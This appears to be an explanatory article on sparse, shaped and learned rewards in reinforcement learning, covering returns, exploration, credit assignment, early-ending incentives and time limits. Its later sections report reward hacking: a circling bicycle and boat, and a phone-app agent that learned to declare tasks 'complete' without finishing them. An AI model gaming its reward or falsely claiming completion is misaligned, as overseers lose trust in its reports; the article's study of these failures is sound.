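# Handcrafted and Learned Rewards in Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning

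## What is a sparse reward, and why is it hard to learn from?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and the designers supply the rule, called the reward function, that calculates it after every action. Nobody tells the system which actions are right, so what it learns depends on what the function rewards and how often the reward varies. A reward given only on success is simple to write down but often very hard to learn from. Designers commonly address this by adding hints and penalties by hand or by fitting a reward function to data, but both remedies cause problems of their own.

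Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The control program is the agent, and the arm, the cup and the room are its environment. At each time step the agent receives the state, which here is the positions of the joints, the cup and the shelf, and picks an action, such as a small turn of one motor. It picks actions using a policy, which is usually a neural network, and learns by changing that policy. An episode is one attempt at the task, starting with the cup on the table and ending in a terminal state, after which no more reward counts. The cup standing on the shelf would be a natural terminal state, and the designers might decide that a broken cup is another.

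### Adding up the reward

The agent's aim is not the reward of the next step but the return, the sum of rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard formula, which for an episode of n steps comes to

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

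Suppose the robot needs five actions: reach, grip, lift, carry and release. The reward is 0 for the first four and 1 for the release, and γ is 0.9. The return from the start is then G₀ = 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.6561. Returns can also be computed backwards, because the return from any step equals that step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step (Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁). The returns are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561, going from the release back to the reach. If the robot takes seven actions instead of five, the return from the start drops to 0.9⁶, about 0.53.

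Discounting therefore favours reaching rewards sooner, though only slightly when γ is close to 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no fixed end. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward, so if the only reward comes at the end, the first four of the five actions above would have a return of zero.

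### What people want, what they measure and what they pay for

A robot's owner wants it to put a cup on a shelf, upright and unbroken, and leave the other crockery in place. That is the goal, though people usually leave much of it unstated. The task metric is how people judge the result, such as the share of 100 test episodes that end with the cup on the shelf. The reward is the number the agent trains on, which might come from a pressure sensor in the shelf. The robot could raise this reward by pressing its gripper on the shelf, while the metric stayed at zero. A robot that knocked two glasses to the floor while placing the cup would score well on the metric but fail to meet the owner's goal.

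A higher total reward doesn't always mean a higher success rate, even in ordinary experiments. In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning* (2020), Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani trained a simulated robot to slide an object to a target. The basic reward was −1 at every step when the object was away from the target and 0 when it was there. In some runs they added further penalties at random moments during training. Several of the robots trained with these penalties collected far less reward during training than the baseline robot but succeeded more often. All settings were trained from one random seed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the result shows why a total reward means little without a separate success rate.

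A sparse reward is the same at almost every step and changes only at rare events such as success, while a dense reward varies from step to step. For the cup, minus the distance between cup and shelf would be a dense reward, since every small movement changes it. Either kind can be handcrafted, meaning that a person wrote its terms and weights, or learned, meaning that an algorithm fitted it to data, such as recordings of people doing the task.

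Whether a reward is handcrafted or learned is independent of whether it is sparse or dense. Current language models, which write text one fragment at a time, are trained with several combinations. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a hand-written rule compares the model's final answer with the known one. This reward is handcrafted and sparse. Another common method fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses. That reward is learned but also sparse, because it scores only the complete response. Process reward models, which score every step of the reasoning, are learned and dense.

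### Two ways to write a sparse reward

Designers usually write a sparse reward either as 1 on success and 0 otherwise, or as −1 at every step until success. The second form gives no more guidance than the first, even though it is never zero, because every step before success gets the same reward whether the cup moves towards the shelf or away from it. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, call it an extreme form of sparse reward, because only the length of the episode distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one.

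The table gives the return for the cup task under each form, assuming success ends the episode and a time limit stops failed attempts after 100 steps.

| Outcome | 1 on success, γ = 1 | 1 on success, γ = 0.99 | −1 per step, γ = 1 | −1 per step, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on shelf at step 10 | 1 | 0.91 | −10 | −9.56 |
| Cup on shelf at step 50 | 1 | 0.61 | −50 | −39.50 |
| No success in 100 steps | 0 | 0 | −100 | −63.40 |

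Without discounting, the first form gives the same return to a robot that takes 10 steps and one that takes 50, while the second gives the faster robot a higher return. With discounting, both give the faster robot a higher return. If episodes can end only in success, the two discounted forms also rank all policies identically, because the second return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the first: (γ × first − 1) / (1 − γ). The rankings can differ if episodes can end in other ways. For example, if breaking a cup also ends the episode, breaking it early gives a return of 0 under the first form, the same as any other failure, but under the second it stops the per-step penalties, which can teach the robot to end episodes early.

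The difficulty of learning from a sparse reward also depends a good deal on whether the episode continues after success. Vasan and colleagues compared three set-ups on a simulated two-joint arm that had to bring its fingertip to a target. The first used a dense reward equal to the negative of the distance to the target, or 1 when the fingertip was inside it. The second gave 1 for each step inside the target and 0 otherwise. Both ran for a fixed 1,000 steps, so the arm could collect more reward by staying in the target. The third gave −1 per step and ended the episode only when the fingertip reached the target almost at rest. With the same learning algorithm and 30 runs of each set-up, the arm learned fastest with the dense reward and slowest with the −1 reward, which also produced the most variation during learning.

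The finished policies ranked differently. Arms trained on −1 per step reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer. On the hard version, they even scored better on the dense reward than the arms trained on it. Arms from the other two set-ups struggled to come to rest at the target. The third set-up also changed when an episode ended and what counted as arriving, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reward function. On two real robot arms, the sparse reward also did better than a dense one, but only marginally. A sparse reward can still lead to better behaviour than a dense one if the agent manages to learn from it.

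### How long random trial takes

An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and it can't learn from a sparse reward until it first succeeds. Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row between two buttons, and gives no feedback before the last press. Every failed attempt earns the same reward, even one with 19 correct presses. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so random pressing opens the lock about once in 1,048,576 attempts. At ten seconds per attempt, the first success takes about 121 days on average, and there is a 37% chance that it takes longer. Each press added to the code doubles the average number of attempts needed.

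If the lock flashes a light after each correct press and resets after a wrong one, each failure reveals one more correct button, so the lock opens after at most 20 failed attempts. Dense rewards are attractive because feedback on each step can shorten the search in this way.

Researchers use a similar puzzle, deep-sea, as a benchmark. The agent starts in the top left corner of an N-by-N grid, drops one row per step, and chooses left or right each time. Only the bottom right corner gives a reward of 1. *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles* (2019) explains that a random agent gets there with probability (1/2)ᴺ, and that each step to the right brings a small penalty, so the only feedback before the goal discourages the moves needed to reach it. In tests reported in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a plain learning algorithm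 could not solve grids deeper than about 14 within 100,000 episodes. The paper's own algorithm, which favours actions whose value is still uncertain, reached the goal at depth 250 in 99 of 100 runs with a million episodes.

So the exponential growth in episodes comes from exploring at random, not from sparse reward alone. A grid of depth 250 has only 62,500 squares, and an agent that heads for the ones it has the least data on can cover them in reasonable time. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) likewise states that the number of episodes needed for this grid grows exponentially with N under undirected exploration but not under directed exploration. The silent lock has no such shortcut, and even someone who never repeats a code needs about half a million attempts on average.

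Most real tasks fall somewhere in between. Many different arm movements will get a cup onto a shelf, so random actions may succeed more often than they would on the lock, and designers can measure how often before training. Vasan and colleagues counted how often an untrained policy hit the target by accident, and judged ten hits in 20,000 steps to be enough. At that rate, about one in eight batches of past experience used by their algorithm would contain a success. They then trained four real robots to find a target by camera, with a reward of −1 per step. All four learned, using between 1.1 and 4.4 hours of robot experience. The time limit on each try also affected the number of accidental hits. One arm averaged 13 when each try lasted six seconds and fewer than 8 when it lasted thirty, since a longer try can leave the arm stuck somewhere useless.

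A better starting policy makes an even bigger difference. If each of the 20 choices is right 90% of the time instead of 50%, the chance of a complete success rises from about one in a million to about one in eight. This helps to explain why sparse rewards can work for language models, which learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. But Yang and colleagues note that the chance of sampling a correct solution still falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning.

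### Which action earned the reward?

Suppose the robot gets the cup onto the shelf after 200 steps. Some of those steps mattered, such as adjusting the angle of the grip, while others were wasted motion and a few may have nearly ruined the attempt. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a late reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

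A simplified version of the cup task, modelled on an example in their survey, shows why an agent can learn so little from a single success. Suppose the agent's first action is to grip the cup, and a firm grip gets it to the shelf whatever the agent does next, while a loose grip never does. In a successful episode without discounting, the return is 1 from the grip onwards and also 1 from each later movement onwards, so the agent can't tell from that episode which action mattered. It has to compare episodes. If it tries both grips equally often, the average return is 1 after a firm grip and 0 after a loose one, against 0.5 overall, so the firm grip is worth 0.5 more than average. The same comparison gives zero for the later movements, whichever the agent picks. Many algorithms estimate this difference, known as the advantage, but a reliable estimate takes a fair number of successes and failures,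 and successes are rare when the reward is sparse.

Most methods also give more credit to actions taken shortly before the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that this reinforces the last few movements even when an early one decided the outcome. They also distinguish delayed rewards, where actions may often affect the outcome but the effect shows up late, from sparse rewards, where most actions don't affect the outcome. The cup task can easily have both problems.

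Failures of exploration and credit assignment are hard to tell apart in practice, because in both cases the agent does not improve. In a standard test problem, the agent must pick up a key and later use it to open a door with a reward behind it. The agent first has to reach the reward through exploration, and credit assignment then has to connect the reward to the key. If the agent's records contain no successes, exploration has failed. The problem is probably credit assignment if the records contain many successes and the policy still does not improve. The survey treats how many successes are enough as an open question. Ten hits in 20,000 steps worked for Vasan and colleagues, but that is a rule of thumb for one algorithm on short reaching tasks.

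Designers can address the problem without changing the reward, by improving exploration or starting from a better policy. If that isn't enough, they need a reward that gives more feedback along the way. They can add smaller rewards by hand for steps such as gripping the cup and lifting it, which is called shaping. This takes knowledge of the task, and Yang and colleagues warn that each added term gives the policy something new to exploit. Designers can instead fit a reward function to demonstrations, pictures of cups on shelves, or people's judgments of the robot's attempts. They then don't have to decide how much reward a good grip should earn, but the quality of the reward depends on what the algorithm infers from the data.

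## Why would an agent end a task early?

A penalty for every step encourages an agent to work quickly, but it can also lead the agent to end the episode without doing the task, as when the robot breaks the cup early. The risk is greatest while the agent rarely succeeds. Designers can check for this risk before training because it depends on only a few numbers.

### When quitting pays

Suppose each step costs c, the shelf is n steps away, and placing the cup earns a bonus B. The robot's current policy succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt also lasts n steps but ends with no bonus. The robot can instead break the cup on its first step, which costs c for the step plus a penalty F. Without discounting, the average returns are

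Trying: pB − cn

Quitting: −c − F

Quitting gives the higher return when −c − F is greater than pB − cn, which rearranges to

pB < c(n − 1) − F

The left side is the bonus the robot can expect from trying. The right side is the total step penalty it avoids by quitting, minus the penalty for quitting.

With c = 1, n = 30, B = 50 and F = 5, breaking the cup returns 29 − 5 = 24 more than a failed attempt to place it, so this is the better choice until the robot succeeds 24/50 = 48% of the time. Breaking the cup always returns −6, while trying to place it averages −25 for a robot that succeeds 10% of the time and −15 for one that succeeds 30% of the time. The reward function still ranks the right policy highest, since placing the cup every time returns 20.

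The success rate needed to make trying worthwhile can easily be higher in real tasks. If failed attempts run to a time limit of 100 steps, trying returns 20p − 100(1 − p) on average, and the robot must succeed about 78% of the time for trying to beat quitting. Discounting also raises this threshold, because the step penalties start immediately and the bonus comes at the end. With the original 30-step attempts, the threshold is 54% at γ = 0.99 and 86% at γ = 0.95.

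### A trap during learning, or a reward that favours quitting

The robot in the example above could in principle learn to stop quitting if its success rate rose far enough. But once it has learned to break cups, it rarely attempts the shelf, so its success rate may never rise that far. If it still tries in one episode out of 20, it gets only 50 attempts to learn from in 1,000 episodes.

With slightly different numbers, quitting is the best policy even for a robot that never fails. The condition becomes B < c(n − 1) − F, which holds in the example whenever the cup starts more than 56 steps from the shelf. From 60 steps away, finishing the task gives a return of −10, which is worse than the −6 for breaking the cup. More training or a better algorithm would only make the robot quit more reliably. Whether the reward function is sound can therefore depend on how far the cup starts from the shelf.

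Designers can tell these two problems apart by recording a successful episode, with a person or a script steering the robot, and calculating its return. If it scores higher than quitting, the problem is in learning, and a better initial policy may solve it. Starting episodes close to the goal may also solve it. Within six steps of the shelf, the robot loses no more reward on the remaining steps than it would from the penalty, so quitting never gives a higher return. The robot can learn to succeed from there before moving to harder starting points. If the successful episode scores lower than quitting, the designers have to change the reward or the rules for ending an episode.

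### Adding a constant to every reward

If an agent can influence how long an episode lasts, adding a constant k to every reward favours policies with long episodes when k is positive and policies with short episodes when k is negative. If every episode lasts T steps, the constant adds kT to the return of every policy, or k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) with discounting, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

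The table adds a constant to every reward in the cup example, with a time limit of 100 steps and no discounting.

| Constant added | Reward per ordinary step | Place cup at step 30 | Break cup at step 1 | Wait until step 100 | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −10 | −7 | −200 | Break cup |
| 0 | −1 | 20 | −6 | −100 | Place cup |
| +1 | 0 | 50 | −5 | 0 | Place cup |
| +2 | +1 | 80 | −4 | 100 | Wait |

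The last row shows lingering, the opposite of early ending. When ordinary steps earn a positive reward, the robot stops collecting it once it places the cup. With a reward of w per step, waiting earns more than finishing when w(T − n) is greater than the completion bonus B, and here 70 is greater than 50. In a task without a time limit, finishing on the next step earns w + B, while waiting forever earns w/(1 − γ). With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, waiting is better whenever the completion bonus is below 99.

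The constant changes the ranking because it doesn't apply after the episode ends. A terminal state is worth zero whatever the other rewards are, so raising or lowering them changes how attractive it is to end the episode. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves an extreme version of this for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves and always takes the action with the highest expected return. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and shows that for this agent, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

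Two theorems follow from certain death being worth exactly zero. If no reward is ever negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, as long as some other action is worth more than zero. If every reward is negative, the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available, because surviving is worth less than zero. Shifting the rewards from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best, although the second theorem strictly requires every reward to be below zero. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they also point out that such an agent would be a safety risk.

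The theorems cover rewards that all have the same sign. The cup task mixes penalties with a bonus, so whether the agent should end it early depends on how they add up. The theorems' conclusions also depend on the assumption that the agent fully knows its environment. Martin and colleagues show that a related ideal agent, which has to learn about its environment, becomes ever more confident that it will survive, because it never observes its own death. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent starts again after each ending and can experience thousands of them, so it can learn from experience that ending the episode increases its total reward.

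### Putting off the costs

An agent that can't end the episode may still be able to delay its costs. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost of 10 counts as 10 now but only 3.7 if it comes 100 steps later, so discounting gives the agent an incentive to put it off.

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated four-legged robot that had six seconds to reach a target up to five metres away. It earned the task reward only in the last second, based on how close it was to the target. Penalties for factors such as motor effort and collisions applied throughout, and they were larger while the robot walked. Arriving early earned nothing extra, so the robot learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment. The team added a penalty of −1 whenever the robot was more than half a metre from the target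 and moving slower than 0.1 metres per second.

A penalty for waiting discourages delay, but it also adds to any other penalties the agent receives at each step. If the agent can end the episode by falling over, the added penalty would make falling more attractive, so designers would need to check again whether quitting early earns more reward than continuing.

### Time limits and real endings

Most training runs stop an episode after a set number of steps. This can bias learning even if the reward function is sound, because of how algorithms estimate a state's value, which is the expected return from that state onward. After each step, many algorithms move their estimate towards r + γv(s′), where r is the reward just received and v(s′) is the current estimate for the next state. If the next state is terminal, they use r alone. Programmers have to choose which rule applies when an episode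 reaches the step limit.

Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for walking and could walk forever, so that at γ = 0.99 the true value of walking is 100. If the program treats the time limit as a real ending, the estimate for the last step moves towards 1. If it treats the limit as an interruption, the estimate moves towards 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Now suppose the robot is stuck in a state where it would receive a penalty of 1 per step forever, so the state's true value is −100. Treating the time limit as a real ending moves the estimate towards −1, which makes being stuck look much better than it is.

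*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) explains that the right way to treat a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If nothing counts after the limit, it is a real ending, and the agent needs to know how much time is left. If the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience, the program should treat it as an interruption.

One experiment compared three ways of handling a time limit on a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 and the other 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, staying put gave 0, and episodes stopped after three steps. A standard agent, which treated the limit as the end of the task but didn't know how much time was left, always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. An agent that knew the time left went to the nearer goal when it could reach it and otherwise stayed put, which is the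 best policy for a three-step task. An agent that treated the limit as an interruption headed for the more rewarding goal, which is the best policy when time is unlimited.

The same choice affected a simulated one-legged hopping robot. With a limit of 300 steps and the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This gained distance but would have led to a fall if the episode had continued. When they treated the limit as an interruption, a hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours. A standard hopper trained without discounting instead learned to stay in place and collect its bonus for staying alive.

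Later experiments with a different algorithm support the interruption rule for tasks without a natural time limit. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested the rule on simulated walking and running robots, with ten runs per setting. They found significant improvements, especially for two robots that reached the time limit more often than the others.

### Pendulums and walkers

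Early ending is easiest to see in a task simple enough to plot. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) simulated a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The policy has one parameter, θ, and sets the motor's torque to θ times the angle of lean. The penalty at each step is the square of the angle plus the square of the torque. Because there is only one parameter, they could plot the average penalty of every policy as one curve, using ten episodes from different starting angles.

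The best policy, with θ at about −0.1, pushes gently against the pendulum's lean. The curve also has a local optimum near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs straight down and the motor uses little effort. A learning algorithm that improves by small steps can get stuck there, because every nearby policy is worse.

They then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees). This removed the false optimum near zero, because the pendulum could no longer hang down and stay there. But it created a new one at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already falling, so the episode ends sooner and costs stop accumulating. Balancing is still the better policy, because an upright pendulum incurs almost no cost, but the agent can get stuck at the false optimum while learning.

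Hämäläinen and colleagues note that early endings usually make learning much faster, so banning them altogether would have a downside. They say this speedup is why standard walking tasks stop when the robot falls. In their tests on a simulated humanoid, ending the episode when any part other than the feet touched the ground removed false optima. They warn that the danger comes from combining early endings with negative rewards.

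Reda and colleagues observed both early ending and lingering in one task, using a two-legged walker. The walker earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for motor effort, collisions and strained joints. It also received a survival bonus for each step on which it had not fallen, and a fall ended the episode. They trained it with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, using ten runs each, and tested all the policies without the bonus to make the scores comparable.

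The walker with a bonus of 1 per timestep scored far higher than the other two. With no bonus it tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced on the spot and never took a step. Standing for the full 1,000 timesteps earns 5,000 in bonuses. Walking for that long without falling would earn the same 5,000 plus the reward for moving. But a learner that tries to walk and falls at timestep 100 collects only about 500 in bonuses, so its early attempts at walking seem worse than standing still.

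### Agents that decide when they are done

Software agents often end an episode by declaring that they have finished. This makes quitting easy, because the agent doesn't have to discover how to end the episode by falling over or breaking something.

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes an agent that learned to end tasks early while navigating a simulated phone app. The agent, a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, looked at a screenshot and chose either to click somewhere or to declare the task complete. The stated reward was 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise. In one training run, the agent began to choose "complete" too early and too often. Its outputs became much shorter and its reward rose quickly, but it was not learning the clicks needed to find the target.

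According to the paper, the agent ended the task early because training calculated the reward mainly from its final output. A successful attempt normally ends with "complete", so the agent could exploit the reward by producing that output without doing the work before it. A per-step cost can't explain this case, and under a strict reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, stopping early earns no more than searching and failing. The paper's explanation therefore suggests that the scoring did not fully check whether the agent had reached the target.

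The researchers responded by keeping mostly click actions in training. Output length then stayed stable and reward rose gradually. They compared the two versions only on length and reward, so it is unclear how many more tasks the agent completed. The fix also suits a simulator where the target screen is known, but on a real phone the agent still has to judge when to stop.

The incentive to stop is easier to calculate in *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that draws an image from a description, inspects the result and either edits it or declares it done, with up to three edits. During training, a separate program checked whether each image matched the description. The main reward depended on the quality of the final image and on whether each edit helped, with a penalty of 0.5 for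 declaring a wrong image done and no bonus for declaring a correct one done.

Let q be the probability that the current image is right. Counting only the main reward's stopping terms, "done" has an expected reward of −0.5(1 − q), which is negative unless the model is certain (q = 1). A second run added a bonus for a correct "done" and a penalty of 0.5 for editing an image that was already correct. This reportedly lowered the confidence at which stopping breaks even from 1.0 to 0.5. With a bonus of 0.5, for example, the expected reward for stopping would be 0.5q − 0.5(1 − q) = q − 0.5, which is positive when the image is more likely right than wrong. This calculation leaves out the penalty for editing correct images, which lowers the threshold further, and the reward for improving an image, which raises it.

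Both runs used the same starting model, descriptions and random seed, and each lasted 500 updates. With the extra terms, accuracy fell from 82 to 79 on a 100-point scale. The drop is small and comes from a single pair of runs, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the bonus and the editing penalty, which were added at the same time. Still, 112 of the 116 failures with the extra terms were wrong images that the model had declared done, which is strong evidence that it was stopping too soon.

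The original reward had the opposite side effect. Stopping never increased the expected reward unless the model was certain, so it used all three edits on average, whether or not the image needed them. After 500 updates, it had turned about 9% of the initially correct images into wrong ones. In one case, the first image showed four giraffes, as requested, but the model counted three, asked for another, and kept asking even after there were five. This reward still gave better accuracy overall because the model repaired 61% of the initially wrong images.

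### Remedies and their side effects

The simplest remedy is a larger penalty for quitting. In the cup example, each extra point of F lowers the threshold by two percentage points, and at F = 29 quitting never pays. That assumes the penalty applies only to deliberate breakage, while a real sensor may not distinguish a cup the robot threw from one it fumbled. If every failed attempt also ends with a broken cup and the same penalty, quitting pays when

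p(B + F) < c(n − 1)

The threshold is then 53% at F = 5 and 37% at F = 29, and no finite penalty brings it to zero. A very large penalty can also stop the robot from trying at all. With F = 150, a robot that succeeds 30% of the time averages −120 if it tries and −100 if it stands still until the time limit. Hämäläinen and colleagues found that an exit penalty made the pendulum's cost curve much easier to optimise, but an agent balancing a pendulum has less reason to avoid risk than a robot carrying a cup.

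A survival bonus cancels some or all of the step cost, so it works like the constants in the table. In the cup example, a bonus between about 0.83 and 1 per step makes trying better than both quitting and waiting, whatever the robot's success rate. A robot that always fails does better by quitting if the bonus is below that range, and by waiting if it is above. If the cup starts 60 steps away, the range narrows to about 0.92 to 1, so a bonus that suits one version of a task may fail on another.

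The right size for the bonus also depends on how easily the agent can survive without doing the task. Reda and colleagues found that robots were more likely to get stuck standing still when the policy chose target joint angles instead of forces, because a fixed set of angles is enough to hold a standing pose. They got around this without changing the bonus by first training from a wider range of starting positions, which made standing still harder to learn, and then returning to the normal start once the robot had a basic gait.

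Designers can avoid much of this tuning by making every reward zero or positive, so that the agent never gains by ending early. Hämäläinen and colleagues did this by replacing each cost x with e⁻ˣ, which turns a cost of zero into a reward of 1 and a very large cost into a reward close to 0. When episodes could end early, this removed the pendulum's false optima without a separate bonus or penalty, and they suggest it as a default.

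In a separate test without early endings, however, the converted rewards led to slower progress than the original costs, averaged over ten runs. They point out that the conversion is more forgiving of temporary errors, so an agent can neglect some parts of the reward and still do well on the rest. The converted reward also gives little guidance far from the goal. The angle term earns about 0.0001 at a lean of 3 radians and about 0.02 at 2 radians, so the agent gains very little by improving from one to the other. If success ends the episode, positive rewards also give the agent a reason to delay finishing again. Such rewards suit tasks like balancing, where the agent should keep going, better than tasks like placing a cup, where it should finish.

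Another approach keeps the reward the same but changes the value the algorithm assigns to the end of a task. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, argues that the usual value of zero is neutral only if ordinary rewards average about zero. Terminal values can also cause problems for hints based on potentials, which are numbers assigned to states. Rewards learned from demonstrations can similarly bias an agent towards ending a task early or prolonging it.

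Kobayashi tested the problem on a simulated double pendulum by shifting its rewards so that they were either all positive or all negative. He compared three ways of handling an ending: giving it a value of zero, ignoring it and using the algorithm's own estimate for the next state, or lowering that estimate. The third method lowered the estimate more when the estimated values were still changing sharply at the ending. The table gives average returns over 12 runs of 2,000 training episodes for two algorithms based on the widely used methods PPO and SAC. Returns are on the original reward scale, so higher is better in every column.

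| Value given to an ending | PPO-based, positive rewards | PPO-based, negative rewards | SAC-based, positive rewards | SAC-based, negative rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,500.9 | 35.6 | 8,662.3 | 35.5 |
| Algorithm's own estimate | 1,030.8 | 61.2 | 9,357.1 | 6,442.9 |
| Lowered estimate | 8,002.7 | 6,019.9 | 9,358.4 | 8,132.1 |

When the value after an ending was set to zero, as is usual, shifting the rewards made both algorithms fail almost completely, although the same shift would be harmless in episodes of fixed length. Ignoring endings fixed only one of the algorithms. The interruption rule that works for time limits is therefore not safe for real endings, where the algorithm never observes what comes next and its estimate may be badly wrong. Lowering the estimate worked for both algorithms, whether rewards were positive or negative.

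The lowered estimate did less well on other tasks. An algorithm that undervalues all endings may also undervalue success, and Kobayashi accepts this, arguing that extra searching does less harm than settling for failure. On a simulated reaching task with negative rewards, the PPO-based algorithm averaged −11.4 with the lowered estimate and −8.6 with the usual zero. With positive rewards on the same task, it averaged −10.3 with the lowered estimate and −12.0 with zero. On a balancing task with a sparse reward, the lowered estimate raised the PPO-based algorithm's score from 496.1 to 724.9, but the SAC-based algorithm scored below 140 with all three methods.

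## How do handcrafted rewards miss what people wanted?

An agent can earn a high return without doing the task even when it can't end the episode early. This usually happens because designers reward something that tends to go with success, such as movement towards a goal, and the agent learns to collect that reward without succeeding. Researchers call this reward hacking, although the agent is only doing what it is rewarded for.

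### A bicycle and a boat

In the late 1990s, two researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Denmark trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. At each step the agent chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. A penalty for falling was enough to teach it to balance. Randløv (1998) reported in a Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

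In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted the agent to ride to a particular place while keeping its balance. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Circles of a certain size are also physically stable on a bicycle, which made them easy to keep riding.

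Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with five positions in a row. Moving onto the last position, the goal, earns 100, and every other move earns −1. To help the agent, the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the three earlier moves toward the goal, so those moves earn 2 each. Going straight to the goal now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But a move forward followed by a move back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting or a time limit, the agent can always raise its return by going back and forth once more and should never finish.

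Discounting can hide this fault. At γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal returns about 103 and going back and forth forever returns about 51, so the agent should finish. At γ = 0.999, the returns are about 106 and 501, so it should never finish. A penalty of 3 for each move away from the goal would remove the gain from going back and forth. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace several well-known failures of this kind to hints that lack such a penalty.

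OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But they score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and used it as the reward.

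The trained boat found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It circled there, timing its passes to hit the targets just as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players. According to OpenAI, no boat could score as much by completing the course normally. A better learning algorithm would not have fixed the problem, because circling earned more reward than racing.

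DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That description fits the bicycle well, since its designers added the reward for progress as a hint. But the boat's score was its entire reward, and the researchers had borrowed it from a game designed for human players. People generally want to win a race, so a score that didn't reward finishing did little harm until an agent tried to maximise it.

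Both cases are anecdotes, so they show that this kind of failure can happen but not how often. They were also easy to spot, because anyone watching could see the bicycle and the boat going in circles. A bad reward is harder to catch when the wrong behaviour it leads to looks plausible.

### Thirty designers and one small grid

Most designers find a reward function by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the numbers and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. The researchers also tested how well the process works on a puzzle called Hungry Thirsty, which is small enough that they could calculate the best policy for any reward function.

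The agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. Each episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only if it is at the food and not thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so a good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

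The reward depends on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so a designer chooses only four numbers. One option is to use the metric itself as the reward, which gives 1 when the agent is fed and 0 when it is hungry.

Booth and colleagues gave this task to 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten whose agents did best on the metric. On average, each participant tried about four reward functions. All the available algorithms could learn from the metric alone, but 97% of the participants added hints, for example by rewarding the agent for not being thirsty.

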